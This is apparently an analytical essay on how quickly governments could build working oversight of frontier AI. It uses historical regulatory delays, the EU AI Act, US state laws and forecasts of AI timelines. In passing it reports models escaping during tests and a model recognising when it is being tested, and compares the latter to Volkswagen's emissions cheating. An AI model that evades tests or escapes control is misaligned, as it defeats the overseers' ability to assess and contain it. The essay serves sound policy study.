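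The Act may not cover what happened, because the models escaped during tests and the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach for this reason. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the research exemption applies, the AI Office may be unable to penalise the clearest harm that frontier models have caused so far. It may have to find a lesser duty that the companies broke, as the FDA did with the mislabelled elixir.

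Older regulators have sometimes acted faster. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data. The company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks, more than a year before the AI Act was in force. But the order concerned privacy, and a data protection authority has no obvious way to deal with a model that can break into computer networks.

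China can already refuse to allow the release of chatbots that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register these chatbots before release. Companies had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. These rules meet most of the definition of working oversight, and they began within months of ChatGPT's success. But the assessment deals largely with whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden or otherwise illegal content, so it is poor evidence of how quickly a government can learn to check for the dangers that the Bletchley countries described.

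| Jurisdiction | Who can act | What they can do | Stage furthest behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office | Demand access, restrict, fine | Enforcement |
| EU, high-risk systems | Mostly national authorities | Little until the duties start in December 2027 | Set-up |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Test with the developer's consent | Mandate |
| United States, federal | President and existing agencies | Issue orders, control exports, test by agreement | Mandate |
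| California, New York and Illinois | State attorneys general | Fine, but only from 2027 in New York and Illinois | Set-up |

For frontier models in the EU, recognition took 8 years 10 months from the 2015 letter, the mandate stage took 9 months and set-up took 2 years. Enforcement has lasted 4 months so far, bringing the total to 11 years 11 months. The length of set-up was partly a choice, because the Act fixed the date on which the office could start using its powers. A reader who considers formal requests for information to be working oversight could end the count in August 2026.

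Britain's experienced testers lack legal powers, but they could start work soon after a law granted them, somewhat as the IVF regulator did in 1991. The American states have laws but no laboratories, and an attorney general's office is unlikely to notice that a published safety plan leaves out a dangerous ability. The Americans best placed to notice work for the federal government, which has no duty to enforce state law.

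## Whether the historical delays apply to AI

The median delay for older technologies doesn't give a good forecast of when AI oversight will start, because AI has already passed some of the stages and some governments are much further along than others. That median is 19 years, which would put the start in January 2034, counting from the open letter of 2015. Almost 12 years have already passed, so AI can no longer match the three quickest cases. The median of the other ten is 23 years, which would move the date to January 2038. A better method is to add up the time needed for only the remaining stages and compare the total with the time left before AI becomes far more capable.

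### Time needed and time available

The United States signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, so its recognition stage is complete, at least on paper, but it has no federal law on frontier AI. The time remaining is M + S + E if the stages run in sequence, or max(M, S) + E if set-up runs alongside the mandate stage. The last two columns show when oversight would start to work if the mandate stage had begun in December 2026.

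| Case | Mandate | Set-up | Enforcement | In sequence | With overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 8 months | 7 months | 6 months | September 2028 | February 2028 |
| Middling | 4 years 10 months | 2 years | 6 months | April 2034 | April 2032 |
| Slow | 10 years 11 months | 3 years 4 months | 6 months | September 2041 | May 2038 |

The quick case uses the eight months Congress took to pass the drug law of 1902 and the set-up time for American aviation oversight. The middle case uses aviation's mandate stage and the two years it took to set up the EU AI Office. The slow case uses the Pentagon's wait for a computer testing centre and the EU's planned set-up time for high-risk AI oversight. All three use aviation's six months for enforcement.

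Two recent forecasts give very different deadlines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably be better off with AI alone than with the world's best human AI researchers and no AI. The researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, according to the podcaster Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

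Every date in the table is too late for the first forecast, but only one is too late for the second, so the choice of forecast matters more than the length of any stage. The length of the mandate stage matters second most. In the middling case, cutting that stage to eight months would move the overlapping date up from April 2032 to June 2029. Set-up would then be the longer stage, and finishing it in advance would move the date up to February 2028. Technical preparation is therefore most valuable if a disaster or a scare makes Congress act quickly.

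A pause in development would also change the answer by adding time. The biologists' pause of 1974 lasted seven months. A pause of that length at the end of 2027 would be long enough only for the table's quick case with overlap.

For general-purpose models in the EU, the only step left is enforcement. The French privacy regulator fined Google eight months after the GDPR began to apply. If the AI Office took as long, it would issue its first fine in April 2027, which might be soon enough even for the earlier forecast. But an AI that can replace researchers may do its most important work inside the company that built it. Because the AI Act exempts research, oversight could arrive on time and still not cover the most important systems.

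### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Simple extrapolations of several trends now give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

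The group has overestimated the pace of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. But most other forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the largest underestimates came from the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events.

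The two forecasts also predict different things, since automating all work is a much larger task than replacing AI researchers. The two sides are closer on a question they both answered. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50 per cent. Even on Erdil's figures, a government would face about a one in five chance of running out of time before 2029, and only oversight built as fast as the quick case would be finished by then.

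### Why AI oversight could be faster

Governments can copy one another's institutions. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that the United States, Japan and Canada set up or announced AI institutes soon after Britain did. Three American states passed similar frontier AI laws within ten months. Copying need not weaken the rules. Europe once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States but later moved towards the American approach. However, copying a law's text saves only drafting time, and disagreement took up most of the mandate stage in the older cases.

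The institutes are an advantage, though not yet a large one. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) describe the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the American government's deepest source of AI expertise, but they think neither the government nor private testers can yet do large-scale testing of models before release.

The small number of developers should help too, as it did with recombinant DNA and vinyl chloride. Training a frontier model is very expensive and needs large data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power can probably detect an unreported project. This advantage may not last, because better methods are making it cheaper to reach a given level of ability, and other people can modify a model once its developer has published it.

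Regulators might also use AI. Skladany points out in *Adaptive AI Laws* that OpenAI's models handle more than a billion prompts a day, far too many for people to check, and that developers already use AI to grade other models. This shows that AI can help with checking, but it is weak evidence that AI would make a regulator faster. AI might shorten set-up by writing tests or reading company documents, but it would not have removed the consultations that held up Ofcom or the five years of argument over the American drug bill.

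### Why it could be slower

AI tests go out of date quickly. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a model may have seen the test questions during training, and users can later change its abilities by training it further or connecting it to other software. The Pentagon's ratings also went out of date quickly, even though computers changed more slowly in the 1980s than AI models do now.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it suspected a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. American regulators exposed this in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, whereas a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending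 it. Realistic tests are also more dangerous with AI, because a model with access to real systems can damage them.

The evidence that AI harms are hard to attribute is mixed. Asbestos took decades to kill, but a model can break into a computer within hours, so regulators should not wait long for the harm to appear. They may find it harder to decide whether to blame the developer, a company that modified the model or the person who used it. If only the developer knows about the harm, they may not hear of it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call this "governance by streetlight", since officials deal with whichever harms they happen to see.

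Competition between countries is the most serious obstacle to a treaty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) models it as a game in which each player gains by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Dasdan judges AI less suited to agreement than past arms control on most of eight dimensions. These are one author's judgements in a preliminary paper, which also gives conditions under which players who meet repeatedly can keep to an agreement by punishing anyone who breaks it. Measurements and trade restrictions supported the Montreal Protocol. Large training runs might be detectable too, but no treaty yet makes anyone responsible for detecting them.

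Competition has done less to prevent domestic laws. The EU and three American states legislated without waiting for China.

### The case for waiting

Some legal scholars think a long delay would be useful. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, a Lawfare article, that lawmakers are much more likely to act too soon than too late, and that early mistakes are hard to correct because companies adapt to a bad law and some come to depend on it. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's fire-safety rule for furniture, for example, became a national standard in practice and filled homes with flame retardants that may be toxic.

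Their main AI example is using computing power to decide which models a law covers. Legislators meant to cover only the largest models, but ordinary models may pass the same threshold a few years later. They also warn that requiring audits and reports is pointless if nobody in government can judge them. An American environmental impact statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and federal auditors have found little information on whether such statements are worth the cost.

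*Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson's longer article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, adds that officials cannot learn enough about a changing industry to write good detailed rules, and that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Small competitors may then find compliance too expensive. The social network Bluesky, for example, stopped operating in Mississippi because of an age-verification law.

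Both articles favor general law. If a chatbot publishes a damaging falsehood about someone, a court can apply defamation law. If an automated machine injures someone, a court can ask whether its design was defective or its user was careless. Judges decide one case at a time, and lawsuits reveal facts that nobody could have predicted.

The older cases support much of the argument about early mistakes. OSHA's exposure limits went out of date because they were hard to change, and the Pentagon's ratings did little to improve security. They give much less support to the claim that general law is enough. Steamboat owners were liable for explosions under the 1838 Act, but many could not pay damages, and the Act had no measurable effect on explosions. A lawsuit is an even weaker remedy if an AI accident costs more than the developer owns.

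AI rules may also be easier to undo than Dickinson and Frazier fear. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) conjectures that AI policies may be easier to reverse than those in other fields, and the EU has since postponed its high-risk duties days before they were due to start. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary laws for new risks that existing law cannot handle, so part of the dispute is whether frontier AI poses such risks.

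### Acting before the evidence is complete

Casper and colleagues answer the case for waiting by distinguishing two kinds of rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model. Process rules govern how a developer works, for example by requiring it to register a model, assess its risks or report an incident. These rules produce the missing evidence, so uncertainty is a reason to pass them. Without them, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

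They list 15 measures of this kind. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine in full and five in part, while the United States and Britain each had only one, a government institute. Some US states have since added some of the others by law.

The American chemicals law of 1976 supports this argument well, because under it officials often needed data on a chemical before they could demand tests. But Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. The requirement to write environmental impact statements is also a process rule, and its cost is not negligible. A report also helps only if someone competent reads it, so there should probably be few process rules at first, with more added as the regulator's staff grows.

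### Laws that wait for a condition

Legislators who cannot tell when a rule will be needed can pass it now and let it take effect later. Skladany proposes laws with triggers, so that they start when a stated event occurs, and laws with sliding scales, so that they tighten as models become more powerful. For example, a law might ban a type of experiment once AI-controlled robots could make new biological agents without human help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made voluntary conditional promises of this kind, but Skladany objects that such promises do not bind every developer, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough.

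Dickinson and Frazier suggest a different condition, the regulator's readiness. Their "sunrise clause" would delay a law until the regulator had enough expertise, agreed measures or working tests. They would pair it with a compulsory review of the law's results and a sunset clause, which ends the law unless legislators renew it.

Skladany's condition could let a law take effect before anyone is able to enforce it, while the other could delay a law indefinitely if the legislature never paid for the staff. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a compromise for the high-risk AI rules, tying their start to the availability of standards but setting a latest possible date. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are simpler but apply whether or not the standards are ready.

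If a law is passed in advance with a trigger, a condition that brings it into force, the mandate stage is already complete when a danger appears. If the agency is also ready, only enforcement remains, so the quick case would take six months instead of 14. The trigger could be based on computing power, which is easy to measure but may soon pick out the wrong models. Dangerous abilities are a better guide, but tests could miss them, and the developer may be the first to know about them. The law therefore needs to require developers to report such abilities and allow the agency to test for them from the first day, before the trigger is met.

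### Approval before release

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove that AI models are safe before release, as drug companies must with medicines. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, which combines compulsory testing with the regulator's power to refuse approval. Drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate, because their future profits depend on getting the next product approved. AI developers probably would too, since they release new models so often.

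The system works for medicines because several conditions hold:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear product | A specific molecule | A model that others can alter |
| Known producers | Yes | Mostly, for now |
| Measurable risks | Common ones, such as liver damage | Few agreed measures of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Registered trials | Often inside the company |
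| Visible development | Usually | Large training runs only |

Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk. Researchers can count how many patients in a drug trial suffer liver damage, but they can't put a model through thousands of potential catastrophes to see how often it causes one. Some possible harms may also be ones nobody has imagined.

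A model may also be dangerous before anyone sells it, whereas an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf does little harm. Thieves could copy the model, and the break-ins disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented those break-ins unless the requirement also covered testing.

Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its conditions. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. Close supervision also takes many people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, whereas the two main AI Office units have 71 staff.

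Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the conditions for approving AI models may not yet exist but could develop through lighter rules and better tests. Drug approval took most of a century to reach its present form, but this is a poor guide to how long AI approval would take, because officials can now copy the basic design. They still need better methods for testing models. Approval with a narrow scope might work sooner. The first American drug licences, in 1902, covered only vaccines, serums and similar products, and AI licences could begin with a few abilities that testers can already measure, such as breaking into computer networks.

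### What governments could prepare

Most of the older preparatory steps already have an AI counterpart.

| Preparatory step | Older example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Bill ready to pass | American drug bill of 1933 | Rival bills and drafts in Congress |
| Incident reporting | Doctors' reports on medicines | Duties in the EU and some American states |
| Agreed tests | Steamboat pressure test | Tests by public institutes |
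| Independent inspection | Voluntary IVF licensing | Auditors under the Illinois law |
| Emergency powers | OSHA's emergency standards | Export controls |
| Industry body | Nuclear operators' institute, INPO | Proposed self-regulatory organisation |

The AI proposals in Congress differ so widely that it may be most useful to draft the less controversial parts now. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say Congress will need to provide money, hiring powers and reporting rules, which would be useful after almost any kind of accident.

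**Incident reports** on medicines often come from doctors, who do not work for the manufacturer, whereas reports on AI will come mainly from developers, who may fear the consequences of reporting. Reports also need a common format before anyone can compare them, and experience with medicines suggests that developing one takes years. Even then, reports may not lead to quick action. The median time between the first report of harm and a drug's withdrawal was six years.

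Tests for models that anyone can download need the most work, because users can remove the safeguards and a test should assume that somebody will. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if no such test exists when officials become alarmed, a ban may look like their only choice. Testing alone would also do little about biological weapons, because vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to produce than a software fix, which programmers can write in days or weeks.

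Auditors could start work before a public agency has enough staff, as the IVF licensing body did. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that California will soon designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks. This may make auditors less dependent on the developers who pay them, because an auditor that approves everything could lose its official status.

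The government tried **emergency powers** in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, including Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. The White House also pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. They had acted faster than any ordinary rule would allow, but nothing required them to replace the restrictions with a permanent rule, as OSHA had to do within six months of issuing an emergency standard. Developers also had no published test to pass. If officials can act so unpredictably, a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may hesitate to tell them.

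The newest proposal is an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested it in the summer of 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law under a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also cite the campaign group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under that arrangement. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead of extending laws written for other purposes to cover AI.

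INPO's history supports their objection, because its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant had little effect until a public regulator closed the plant. Still, the nuclear companies set INPO up within nine months, and an AI body could begin writing standards while Congress argued about an agency to oversee it. The AI body would find it harder to keep its members cooperating, because AI developers compete for the same customers and one of them might gain from another's accident. American power companies mostly served separate regions and expected to share the blame for any accident.
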